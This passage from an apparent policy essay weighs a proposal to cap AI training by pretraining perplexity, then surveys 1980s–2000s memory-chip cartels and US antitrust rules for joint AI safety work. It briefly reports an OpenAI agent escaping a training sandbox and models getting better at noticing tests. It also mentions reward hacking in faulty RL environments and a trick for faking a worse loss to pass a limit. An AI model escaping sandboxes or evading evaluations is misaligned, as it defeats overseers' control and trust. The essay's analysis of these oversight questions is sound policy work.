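A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), arguing that most of what AI models can do comes from getting better at prediction. He also published OpenAI's scores, even though they would help its competitors. OpenAI measures these scores on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The last two columns of the table below follow from the published losses if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

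| Stage | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be but expects models to become harder to audit and better at noticing when someone is testing them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross it until they reached a concrete safety milestone. This might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

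OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind. In September, one of its AI agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment used for training. In response, the company paused work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That description is fair until developers agree on a number, because Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new capabilities will appear, not a proposed stopping point.

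Choosing the number would be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects this and other reactions. A member of METR's staff, speaking personally, still preferred limiting perplexity to limiting compute, because developers are making much of their progress by using compute more efficiently. A compute limit would miss those gains, but perplexity falls whenever a model's predictions improve, whatever the cause.

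### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's figures, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A ceiling between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

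OpenAI's chart shows the same problem over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. A ceiling set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, though the chart may not fully account for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens.

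Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a ceiling would miss. The study covers 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fits a linear formula to predict a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a fixed ceiling, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

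If the result also holds for the leading developers' private models, a perplexity ceiling would at most halve the pace, and a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure whether it does. The models in the study came from developers who were free to improve both stages of training, and a ceiling on the first would lead them to put more effort into the second.

Kaplan counts this shift toward reinforcement learning as another drawback. It can teach a model to get rewards in ways its developers did not intend, so he thinks relying on it more heavily may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

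Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely tied to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but outsiders would find them harder to check. Anthropic's cuts to METR's November report showed this difficulty for the measure of how much AI speeds up research.

### How a developer could fake a worse score

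Kaplan's remaining objection is that a developer could raise its model's loss while barely reducing what the model can do. A developer close to the ceiling would want a bad score, whereas companies usually want a good one, which is why evaluators worry that a model has seen the test in training.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every token containing a Z. A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token in every 1,000 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a billion. Each would have a loss of about 20.7, which would raise the average loss by about 0.02. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would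 then score 0.70 and appear to comply with a limit that forbids losses below 0.69.

Competent auditors would probably catch this trick by reading the training code and data. They could also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appeared. But Larsen and colleagues point out that it may not always be clear what counts as cheating. For example, a developer might have a good technical reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also worsen its score on the standard test.

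Even honestly reported scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one model divides the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.92. If the other divides it into 170, its loss per token is 0.71, and it would seem far closer to the ceiling. Dividing the total loss by the number of words would give both models a score of 1.2.

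Anthropic and OpenAI also test their models on different private code. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create one test for everyone. It would be harder to make sure that a developer submitted its best model.

### Targets and ceilings

| | A roadmap target | A ceiling on AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains by departing from it | A chipmaker that gets there early | A developer that goes past it while others wait |
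| How a company might mislead others | By making its technology look more advanced | By making its model look less capable |
| What outsiders can measure | The features of a chip that anyone can buy | Only what the developer lets them test |
| Who revises it | Working groups from across the industry | Nobody has decided |

A chipmaker could miss a roadmap target without harming its competitors, so nobody needed to enforce the targets. A ceiling on AI progress, however, can be undermined by a single developer. If four companies stop at a loss of 0.70 and a fifth secretly trains a model to 0.66, the fifth gains an advantage because the others kept their word. Memory chip makers faced the same temptation to cheat when they tried to limit output. Agreeing on a ceiling would also carry more antitrust risk than sharing a forecast.

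Chips were easier to check because companies sold them, so a competitor could buy one, cut it open and measure its lines under a microscope. Even so, the names of chip generations gradually stopped matching any measurement on the chip. A "7-nanometre" chip has no important feature seven nanometres wide, and in 2021 Intel renamed one of its 10-nanometre processes "Intel 7" to match how competitors labelled theirs. This did little harm, since customers could judge the chips by their speed and power use. Outsiders couldn't test an AI model that its developer used only internally, even though it could be speeding up the developer's research.

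A ceiling could also start a race to reach it. If developers agreed to stop at 0.70, a company at 0.74 would know how far its competitors were likely to go and might hurry to get there first. Once there, it could keep improving its training methods without using them on a large model. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. If the agreement ended, the company could quickly catch up to where it would have been, and anyone who had stolen the methods could use them at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. But they support even a ceiling without this limit if an independent body oversees it, because an overhang cancels the benefit only if the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time did good.

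The roadmap changed its dates when the leading companies beat them, and few people objected to finer chips arriving sooner. But a limit on AI would be worthless if it moved whenever developers approached it. A developer about to reach the limit would have the strongest reason to argue that monitoring was now good enough to lift it, and would probably know more about its models than anyone who disagreed. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they do not name an institution to make that decision. One safeguard would be to keep the limit in place until evaluators with no stake in the companies confirmed that developers had met a milestone for monitoring. Developers would have to define that milestone before any of them came close to the limit, when they did not yet know whom a strict definition would hold back.

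Milestones of this kind are targets, so the chipmakers' experience is more encouraging here. Developers could write a roadmap for safety research that lists the monitoring methods they would need at each level of capability and marks the unsolved problems in red. Their suppliers and university researchers would know what to work on, and a developer that wanted the ceiling raised would have a commercial reason to solve those problems early. But if one solution raised the ceiling for everyone, each developer would be tempted to let the others fund the research.

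## Supply limits and collusion among chipmakers

Memory-chip makers have jointly limited supply at least twice. Between 1986 and 1991, Japanese companies did so under a trade agreement that the US government demanded, and from about 1998 to 2002, companies from several countries did so in secret. In both cases, computer makers paid more, and chipmakers outside the arrangements won customers from those inside. AI developers that agreed to slow down would want to prevent harm, not raise prices, but they could still profit at their customers' expense and lose ground to developers that didn't agree.

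### Price floors for Japanese chips

Demand for memory chips slumped in 1985, and Japanese producers kept selling at very low prices. According to Tech Monitor, American memory producers lost $2 billion in 1985 and 1986, and their Japanese competitors lost $4 billion. Micron, a small Idaho company that made only DRAMs, complained to the US government that four Japanese companies were dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor made a similar complaint about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data when the power is off. In March 1986 the Commerce Department announced preliminary duties of 20 to 109 percent on the newer DRAMs.

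Japan settled in July, shortly before the deadline for final duties. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, describes how the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement controlled prices:

1. Each Japanese company reported its American sales and its production costs to the Commerce Department.
2. Every quarter the department used these figures to calculate a minimum price for that company's chips in the United States.
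3. The Japanese government undertook to stop exports to the United States below that price, and to monitor prices in other countries.

American chipmakers insisted on the monitoring because they also competed with Japanese companies in Europe and Asia. If the price floors had applied only in the United States, American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign competitors.

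The price floors ignored how chipmakers normally set prices. Suppose a company spends $6 on each of its first million chips and, after raising its yield, $2 on each of the next four million. If it charges $3.50 from the start, it loses $2.5 million on the first million chips and earns $6 million on the rest. A price floor based on its early costs would require it to charge at least $6, so it would sell fewer chips and take longer to bring its costs down. The economist Kenneth Flamm calls the low opening price forward pricing. He argued in *Mismanaged Trade* that it explained what Japanese companies were charging in the mid-1980s, according to *Flawed Policy*, Jeffrey Hart's review in Issues in Science and Technology. American dumping law often ignored the practice. Flamm's *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* reports that about 60 percent of dumping cases since 1980 rested on sales below an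 estimated average cost.

### How Japan cut its output

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had to raise export prices but had no legal power to order companies to make fewer chips. It published supply and demand forecasts to guide production, and it might delay the export licences of companies that ignored them. Many companies evaded the guidance at first. Traders bought cheap chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 a chip was worth more than $40,000 a trip.

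In February 1987 MITI recommended cutting output by 10 percent. The American industry association accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages", although Japanese companies would probably have had to sell less to charge more. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who had pushed for the dumping cases, later described the result as "a government-led cartel".

American officials still suspected Japanese companies of selling too cheaply in other countries. In March the CIA lured Oki's sales agents into selling below the price floor in Hong Kong, and American negotiators showed the invoices to the Japanese. In April President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, partly because of these sales and partly because American chipmakers were not selling more in Japan. The Japanese companies then followed MITI's guidance more closely, so the US government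 had in effect helped enforce a cartel against its own computer industry.

### Who gained and who paid

The price of a DRAM chip usually falls fast after its introduction, but the price of the 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Flamm estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*.

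Irwin thinks a boom in computer sales was the main reason for the rise, and that MITI's guidance made it worse by discouraging companies from building new capacity. Flamm puts more weight on collusion, first under MITI and later among the companies themselves. He found large price differences between North America, Western Europe and Asia, which a worldwide boom would not explain. The same kind of price floor applied to EPROMs, but their price did not jump. Japanese companies had a much smaller share of the EPROM market, and American producers had never left it. This suggests that the floors did the most damage where the companies they covered had few competitors.

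Collusion seems to have outlasted the guidance. MITI intervened less from 1989, yet American DRAM prices stayed well above the estimated floors. *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor Trade Arrangement* (Park, 2009) estimates that Japanese companies' margins on the next generation, the one-megabit DRAM, were far higher than if each company had priced its chips to make the most of its falling costs, which suggests collusion. But Park also found that prices did not, on average, exceed the cost of making one more chip. That is hard to reconcile with market analysts' estimate, cited by Irwin, that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in profit on these chips in 1988 alone.

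Irwin also cites a rough estimate of the gains and losses:

| Group | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| American buyers | Lost $1.2 billion |
| Foreign chipmakers | Gained $835 million |
| American chipmakers | Gained $260 million and about 2,300 jobs |

By this estimate, foreign chipmakers received about 70 cents of every dollar that American buyers lost. Each American chip job cost buyers more than $500,000, and by another rough calculation, computer makers cut one job for every job saved in DRAMs. Micron's sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988, but the American companies that had left the DRAM market did not return. Baldwin (1994) points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floors did not apply inside Japan, which gave Japanese computer makers an advantage over foreign ones.

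High prices also helped three South Korean companies, Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, enter the market faster. The agreement did not cover them, so they could sell as many chips as they could make while Japanese restraint kept prices high. Park suggests that the extra sales also let latecomers compete to develop the next generation of chips.

American computer makers complained from the autumn of 1986, but IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem did not form a lobbying group until 1989. The governments dropped the price floors in 1991.

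### The memory-chip cartel

By the late 1990s Samsung was the largest DRAM maker in the world. LG, formerly Goldstar, sold its chip business to Hyundai's chipmaker, which became Hynix, the second-largest DRAM maker. Samsung and Hynix took part in a secret cartel with companies from Germany, Japan and the United States. The European Commission later dated the cartel's start to July 1998, and American prosecutors charged companies with fixing prices from April 1999 onward.

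Sales representatives at DRAM makers contacted their counterparts at competing companies before quoting prices to the big computer makers. If Dell asked three suppliers for quotes, each would normally try to undercut the other two, but suppliers that had agreed on $3 a chip could all quote $3. The companies later exchanged sales figures to check that nobody had charged less than the agreed price. The Department of Justice's *Japanese Company Agrees To Plead Guilty To Participating In DRAM Price-Fixing Conspiracy* (2006) also describes a rigged auction held by Sun Microsystems, in which the suppliers agreed who would win and the others submitted bids meant to lose. Senior executives also met to discuss cutting production.

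The cartel broke down for much of 2001. Hynix was close to bankruptcy, and from April to November the other members cut prices to drive it out of the market. State-owned Korean banks rescued Hynix, and the companies went back to fixing prices until American investigators sent out a subpoena in June 2002.

Four companies pleaded guilty. Fines on companies and individuals totaled more than $731 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Elpida Memory Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2006).

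| Company | Fine | Executives who had agreed to prison terms by November 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (South Korea) | $300 million | Four, for seven to eight months |
| Hynix (South Korea) | $185 million | Four, for five to eight months |
| Infineon (Germany) | $160 million | Four, for four to six months |
| Elpida (Japan) | $84 million | One, for seven months |

Micron avoided a fine by cooperating with investigators, although one of its sales managers admitted withholding and altering documents. According to an announcement by the State of Maine, memory makers later agreed to pay $173 million to consumers, schools and government offices.

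In *Collusion Along the Learning Curve*, Asmat (2016) compared the output of 11 cartel members with that of chipmakers outside the cartel. Asmat designed the study before joining the Justice Department's antitrust division as an economist. During the cartel's first phase, the price of the 16-megabit chip, the oldest of the three main generations, rose by up to 25 percent, while the prices of the two newer generations fell. Relative to outsiders, cartel members cut their output of the 16-megabit chip but did not clearly cut their output of the newer ones. If outsiders' growth accounted for half the difference between the two groups, total output of the 16-megabit chip fell by 3 to 25 percent.

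Market shares alone would predict the opposite. Cartel members made 97 percent of the newest chips and only 76 percent of the oldest, so they should have found the newest easiest to control. Asmat argues that the temptation to cheat is greater on a new chip. A company that secretly makes more old chips gains only the extra sales, but one that secretly makes more new chips also gets practice that lowers its future costs. In most chip generations, the companies that start production first remain the largest producers. This pattern was much weaker for the newest of the cartel's three generations, which suggests that some members broke the agreement and overtook others.

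Frontier AI models are more like the new chips. A developer that broke an agreed limit would have a better model to sell and could use it to build the next one faster. Developers would therefore probably find it easier to agree to keep up the price of an old model than to hold back a new one, although people are worried about the new models.

### Joint research and collusion

A research consortium could make collusion easier. Executives of competing companies meet regularly and learn about each other's costs. Members that use the same methods may come to have similar costs, which makes it easier to agree on a price. Members can also shut a company out of the research as punishment for undercutting the others. Asmat lists cooperative research among the market features long known to help companies collude.

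In *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, Michelle Goeree and Eric Helland tested whether companies used research ventures to collude. In 1993, American antitrust authorities promised to spare the first company that confessed to a cartel before an investigation began. This made collusion riskier, because any member might confess, but it did not change the value of joint research. The policy should therefore have made no difference to companies that joined ventures only for the research. Goeree and Helland studied ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 and found that companies became less likely to join one after 1993. The probability fell by about a third among computer and chip makers, so some of them had probably joined partly to collude.

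The study did not look at prices, so it does not show that companies colluded. Honest companies might also have stayed away because they feared any contact with competitors would look suspicious. Congress extended legal protection to joint production that same year, which makes the policy's effect harder to isolate, although that change should have encouraged companies to join.

Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2014), in *Collusion Through Joint R&D*, used market shares instead. Companies that become more efficient through joint research should win customers from outsiders, while companies that collude to raise prices should lose them. American ventures that linked companies in unrelated markets seemed to make their members more efficient. But direct competitors with many ties through several ventures at once lost market share, as they would under collusion. However, companies already losing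 market share may have been more eager to join, and the researchers' correction for this depends on statistical assumptions.

No published evidence ties SEMATECH itself to price fixing, but researchers have hardly looked for it. Flamm and Wang counted only three rigorous studies of the consortium by 2003, and none of them looked for collusion. Collusion could explain why members' profits rose relative to those of other chipmakers, but so could the boom in microprocessors. American chipmakers also gained market share in SEMATECH's early years, whereas a cartel would normally lose it.

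Some of the companies in the DRAM cartel had worked together through SEMATECH. Samsung, Hyundai and Siemens, whose chip business became Infineon, joined its project on 300-millimetre wafers in the mid-1990s. However, Asmat reports that cartel executives apparently arranged their meetings among themselves, not through an industry group. Micron had left SEMATECH years earlier, and Elpida's Japanese parent companies had never belonged. Two SEMATECH members, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, had a strong interest in cheap memory and were among the computer makers the cartel overcharged.

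The leading AI developers compete directly with each other but are increasingly connected through industry bodies, joint testing and shared investors. Duso and colleagues found signs of collusion in networks of this kind. A safety consortium could reduce this risk by giving board seats to large customers, who would lose money if the developers colluded.

### Who would profit from an AI slowdown

A slowdown could make AI developers richer even if none of them raised prices. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to train and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, until a competitor releases a better one. If that happens after ten months, the developer loses $1 billion. If all developers agree to slow down and the model stays ahead for 20 months, the developer makes $4 billion. Customers pay the same price but wait longer for a better model.

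Chinese developers would benefit too if they stayed outside the agreement. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose they are 10 points behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both groups gain 13 points a year, the pace Ivanov measured for the best downloadable models. If only the leaders halve their pace, the gap closes in about a year and a half.

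In practice, catching up might take longer. Developers that are behind often learn from the leaders' published methods and train on the output of the leaders' models, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. American export rules also limit the computing power that Chinese companies can buy or rent, whereas Korean chipmakers faced no comparable barrier in the 1980s.

The 2026 memory shortage is another example of how outsiders can benefit. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes how the shortage has helped chip suppliers and their shareholders and hurt the makers and buyers of phones and laptops. A class action accuses the three largest DRAM makers of conspiring to restrict supply, though strong demand from AI data centres could explain the shortage without a conspiracy. CXMT, a Chinese producer, has been selling memory in some markets at much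 lower prices, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Thank the China Hawks for Higher Prices of Digital Devices* (2026).

When a cartel raises the price of memory chips, new producers help the public. Korean DRAM brought prices down when it arrived, and it was as safe as Japanese DRAM. But if AI is dangerous in itself, a developer that ignores the agreed limit could cause the harm that the others slowed down to prevent. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore want governments to bind outsiders to the limit too, which would remove the competition that normally protects customers from a cartel.

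Critics already suspect the leading developers' motives. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their commercial lead. The details of a proposal would show how far this suspicion is justified, because the companies proposing it would lose customers under a limit that bound only themselves but gain them from a law that banned open-weight models and let the companies carry on.

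Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, describes a related trade-off. If there were fewer AI companies, they might race less and agree on standards more easily, but they would also find it easier to collude, and power would be more concentrated.

### How buyers would notice

Computer makers could see what memory chips cost. eWeek's *Samsung to Pay Up in Chip Price-Fixing Case* reports that Michael Dell, whose company was one of the cartel's largest customers, once publicly criticised the memory makers. Out-Law News (2005) reports that sharp price rises in 2001 prompted the American investigation. Even so, the cartel had been fixing prices for about three years when the subpoena arrived.

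Falling prices can hide collusion. One company admitted in its plea agreement that the cartel had made "agreements to limit the rate of price declines". Buyers of the newer chips saw prices fall during the cartel and could not know how much further they would have fallen without it. AI customers are also used to getting more for their money every year, so they might not notice if the improvement slowed.

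Developers could secretly agree to slow down and present the delay as caution. This would be harder to detect than an openly announced slowdown because customers cannot examine an unreleased model. They might become suspicious if several companies delayed their models at once for similar reasons, especially if developers outside the group kept improving. If a developer said it was holding a model back for safety, evaluators inside the company could check whether its tests had found a problem and whether anyone was working to fix it.

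Checking that AI developers are keeping to an honest agreement would also make it easier for them to fix prices. Cartel members exchanged sales figures to catch cheats, and AI developers would need to know about each other's training runs for the same reason. That information would also show them when competitors planned to release new models and how much spare capacity they had. An independent evaluator could collect the details and tell the other developers only whether each company had kept to the agreed limit.

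### Whether a good purpose changes the result

An agreement to limit supply can act as a cartel even when its purpose is respectable. American officials wanted the 1986 agreement to stop what they considered unfair pricing, and they ended up enforcing a cartel that charged their own computer makers more. It probably worked better than the later, secret cartel in one respect, because two governments could punish companies that violated it. Supporters of an AI slowdown can argue that it has nothing in common with a cartel, since the memory makers colluded for money and AI developers would be giving up progress to reduce the chance of a disaster. That difference in motive matters when judging the people involved, but the 1986 agreement shows that a good motive doesn't rule out a cartel's effects.

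The economic difference is what the public gets in return. Suppose that waiting for better AI costs the public $200 billion, and that a disaster would cost $20 trillion. A slowdown that cut the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1 percent would prevent $400 billion of expected harm, which is more than the wait costs. One that cut it only to 2.5 percent would prevent $100 billion and leave the public worse off. The developers might make the same profit and be equally sincere in both cases. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, but they show that even a well-intentioned slowdown benefits the public only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost.

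A slowdown could also avoid some of the harm a cartel causes. The memory makers restricted a product that customers already wanted to buy. AI developers could limit the training of new models while competing freely to sell existing ones. They could use the computing power freed from training to serve more customers, which might lower prices for existing models. A limit on the total number of chips would be much closer to MITI's guidance, because it would restrict both training and the supply of existing models.

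The developers' response to strict terms would be better evidence of their motives than their public statements. The terms could require them to spend the money they saved on safety research, leave every price and sales decision to each company, and let the limit expire unless independent evaluators found that the danger remained. Companies that mainly wanted a safer technology would have little reason to refuse these terms, which would remove much of the gain for those that mainly wanted higher profits.

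## What antitrust law allows rival AI developers to agree

Since 1984 American law has given special protection to joint research among competitors, and the chip consortia relied on it. The protection does not cover agreements to make or develop less. AI developers can therefore share safety tests, and probably a research cluster, at little legal risk, but a court might rule a joint pause illegal without considering their reasons for it. In 2026 the leading developers sought an exemption, and by early December Congress had not decided whether to grant it.

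### Two ways of judging an agreement

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which has four steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition in a particular market, for example by raising prices or delaying better products.
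2. The companies show that it also helps competition, perhaps by creating something that none of them could make alone.
3. The plaintiff may answer that they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.
4. If both the harm and the benefit survive, the court weighs them.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means the court will not hear a justification. Price fixing is the standard example. Courts usually treat agreements to limit output the same way, because making less of a product raises its price. The memory-chip cartel fell into this category, and its executives went to prison. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, but they have little defence in a per se case once the plaintiff proves the agreement. The two sides therefore often fight hardest over which test applies.

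A restriction can avoid per se treatment if a genuine joint project needs it. For example, two developers that write a hacking test together may promise each other to keep the questions secret, and a court would judge that promise as part of the project.

### What Congress gave research consortia

In the early 1980s, American companies complained that fear of antitrust suits kept them from doing research together as Japanese companies did. Congress responded with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. In 1993 it extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). The change came too late to help US Memories, which had failed three years earlier.

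According to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the venture loses a civil suit, it pays only actual damages, whereas antitrust plaintiffs can normally collect three times their loss. It can also recover its lawyers' fees if the suit against it was frivolous.

The limit on damages can save companies a lot of money. Suppose an unlawful agreement costs ten million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, for a total loss of $240 million. The companies would normally owe three times that, or $720 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one company. A protected venture would owe $240 million plus interest and costs.

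To get this limit, a venture must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the members and describes their aims, and the government publishes a summary. SEMATECH filed its notice in 1988. Competitors and customers could then see who was cooperating and on what, and could object.

The NCRPA has never given anyone immunity. A consortium that uses joint research to raise prices can still lose in court.

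### What the act leaves out

The act defines a joint venture broadly enough to include experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. It then excludes a list of activities, of which these matter most for AI:

| Excluded activity | Exception | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information about prices, costs, sales or members' own production | Where the venture reasonably needs it | Telling competitors about launch dates or spare computing capacity |
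| Restricting members' other research | Where reasonably required to stop misuse of the venture's results or of secrets that members contributed | Forbidding members to work on larger models |
| Restricting production outside the venture | None | Capping the size of each member's training runs |
| Restricting what members sell | Sharing the venture's own output among members, and licensing its inventions | Agreeing to delay a release |
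| Dividing up markets | None | Leaving business customers to one developer and consumers to another |

An excluded activity isn't automatically illegal. It falls back under ordinary antitrust law, with triple damages and, for some agreements, per se illegality.

The exception for outside research is narrow. A developer that lends a confidential model to a joint project could forbid the others to copy its methods in their own work, but it could not rely on the act to stop them from training a bigger model that used nothing from the project. The exclusion for outside production has no exception, so developers could not avoid it by forming a consortium whose stated purpose was to slow down. But a venture may limit its own production. If three developers trained a model together, the act would cover their decision about how large to make it, but not a joint decision about when each could sell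 it to the public.

The act therefore protects joint work but very few agreements to limit work. This suited SEMATECH, because its members wanted to move faster and its by-laws kept it out of their products and prices. An agreement to pause AI development would fall outside the act however a court classified training. The pause would restrict members' other research if training counts as research, and production outside the venture if training counts as production.

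In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers over a programme, begun in the 1950s, for sharing pollution-control technology. It alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing the devices and had delayed fitting them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could fairly object that a joint pause would delay the dangerous product, not the protection against it. But a developer that promised not to adopt a safety method before its competitors did would be in much the same position as the carmakers.

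### Shared safety tests

Joint tests fit the National Cooperative Research and Production Act well. Developers would write the tests together, run them and exchange the results, much as SEMATECH's members compared machines. They could also argue under the rule of reason that better tests make products more reliable and that sharing them saves each company from repeating the same work.

Yet developers have been cautious even here. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 pilot to models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that antitrust worries had also limited its members' discussions of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a competitor's outputs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that members had talked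 cautiously about how to identify distillation but not about how to counter it. It also acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may hold companies back. Companies that do not want to share something can easily use antitrust law as an excuse.

Just Security argues that the NCRPA's notification process will rarely help, because AI researchers who discover a danger cannot wait for a formal contract before calling their counterparts. A standing consortium could solve part of this problem. Its members could sign one agreement covering a broad programme of tests and warnings, file one notice, and update it when a company joined. Their researchers could then speak to each other within known limits. A small developer outside the consortium would still have to ask its lawyers each time.

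Antitrust risk depends as much on what rival developers tell each other as on why they are talking. An independent evaluator could test unreleased models and share only the flaws, such as a model's ability to help design a weapon, which would keep release plans out of the exchange. Each company could then act on the findings by itself. Companies would take a larger risk if they also agreed how to respond to a bad result, because a agreement not to release any model that fails a test, for example, is a joint limit on products.

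Rival developers could also coordinate through a standards body. In 2004 Congress extended the NCRPA to organisations that write technical standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies taking part. A body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone might not qualify, so giving smaller developers the vote they demand would also help the large ones legally.

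### A pooled cluster

A shared cluster for safety research is also a joint venture under the act, which expressly allows members to set up common facilities. Members could agree how much compute each would contribute, how to divide it and who would own the results. They would need to know how much each member contributed, but not how competitors used the rest of their chips.

Developers could each agree to contribute 5 percent of their compute to a pool and decide for themselves where to take it from. But if they promised one another to take all of it from capability research, they would be restricting their other research, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) would not cover that promise.

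The law places more conditions on a cluster used for production. The 1993 extension excludes production in existing facilities unless the venture makes a new product or uses a new technology. A new jointly trained model might qualify, but running the members' current models on their current machines would not. The limit on damages applies only if the main production facilities are in the United States and any foreign members come from countries whose antitrust law treats American companies fairly in such ventures.

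Belfield's proposal would eventually have the largest developers give up their own training and rely on a single joint model, which would remove most of the competition among them. The research act would not cover their promise to stop separate work. A court or an enforcement agency might treat the arrangement as a merger.

### Refusing compute to others

If the main cloud companies agreed to turn away any developer that refuses safety tests, antitrust law would treat this agreement among competitors as a group boycott. Each company could lawfully adopt the same rule alone, since a company can generally choose its customers. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) would not protect them, because the agreement restricts what each company sells.

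The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners* (1961). A gas industry association tested burners for safety and gave approved ones a seal. After it twice refused the seal to one manufacturer's burner, gas utilities in the association would not supply gas for it. The manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests. The Court ruled that the arrangement was illegal if these allegations were true. In a comparable AI arrangement, members would withhold compute instead of gas, and Google would be both a compute supplier and an AI developer.

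An agreement between rivals can break antitrust law even if they sincerely want to stop wrongdoing. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of dress designers that refused to supply shops selling copies of its members' designs. Even if the copying was unlawful, the designers could not police it themselves through a boycott.

The court has since become more lenient. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it applied the rule of reason to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. It said that such exclusions deserve per se treatment only in some circumstances, such as when the group controls something that competitors need and cannot easily get elsewhere. A refusal by cloud companies would change a developer's behaviour only if the developer had nowhere else to go, but that control over supply would also make the companies' safety terms legally dangerous.

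A consortium that set terms for using its own pooled cluster would face much less antitrust risk. A developer that refused the terms would lose access to the cluster but could still rent compute from any willing supplier. The terms would need to be objective, and a developer's competitors should not decide whether it had met them.

### A coordinated pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed scheme for a pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes how it works:

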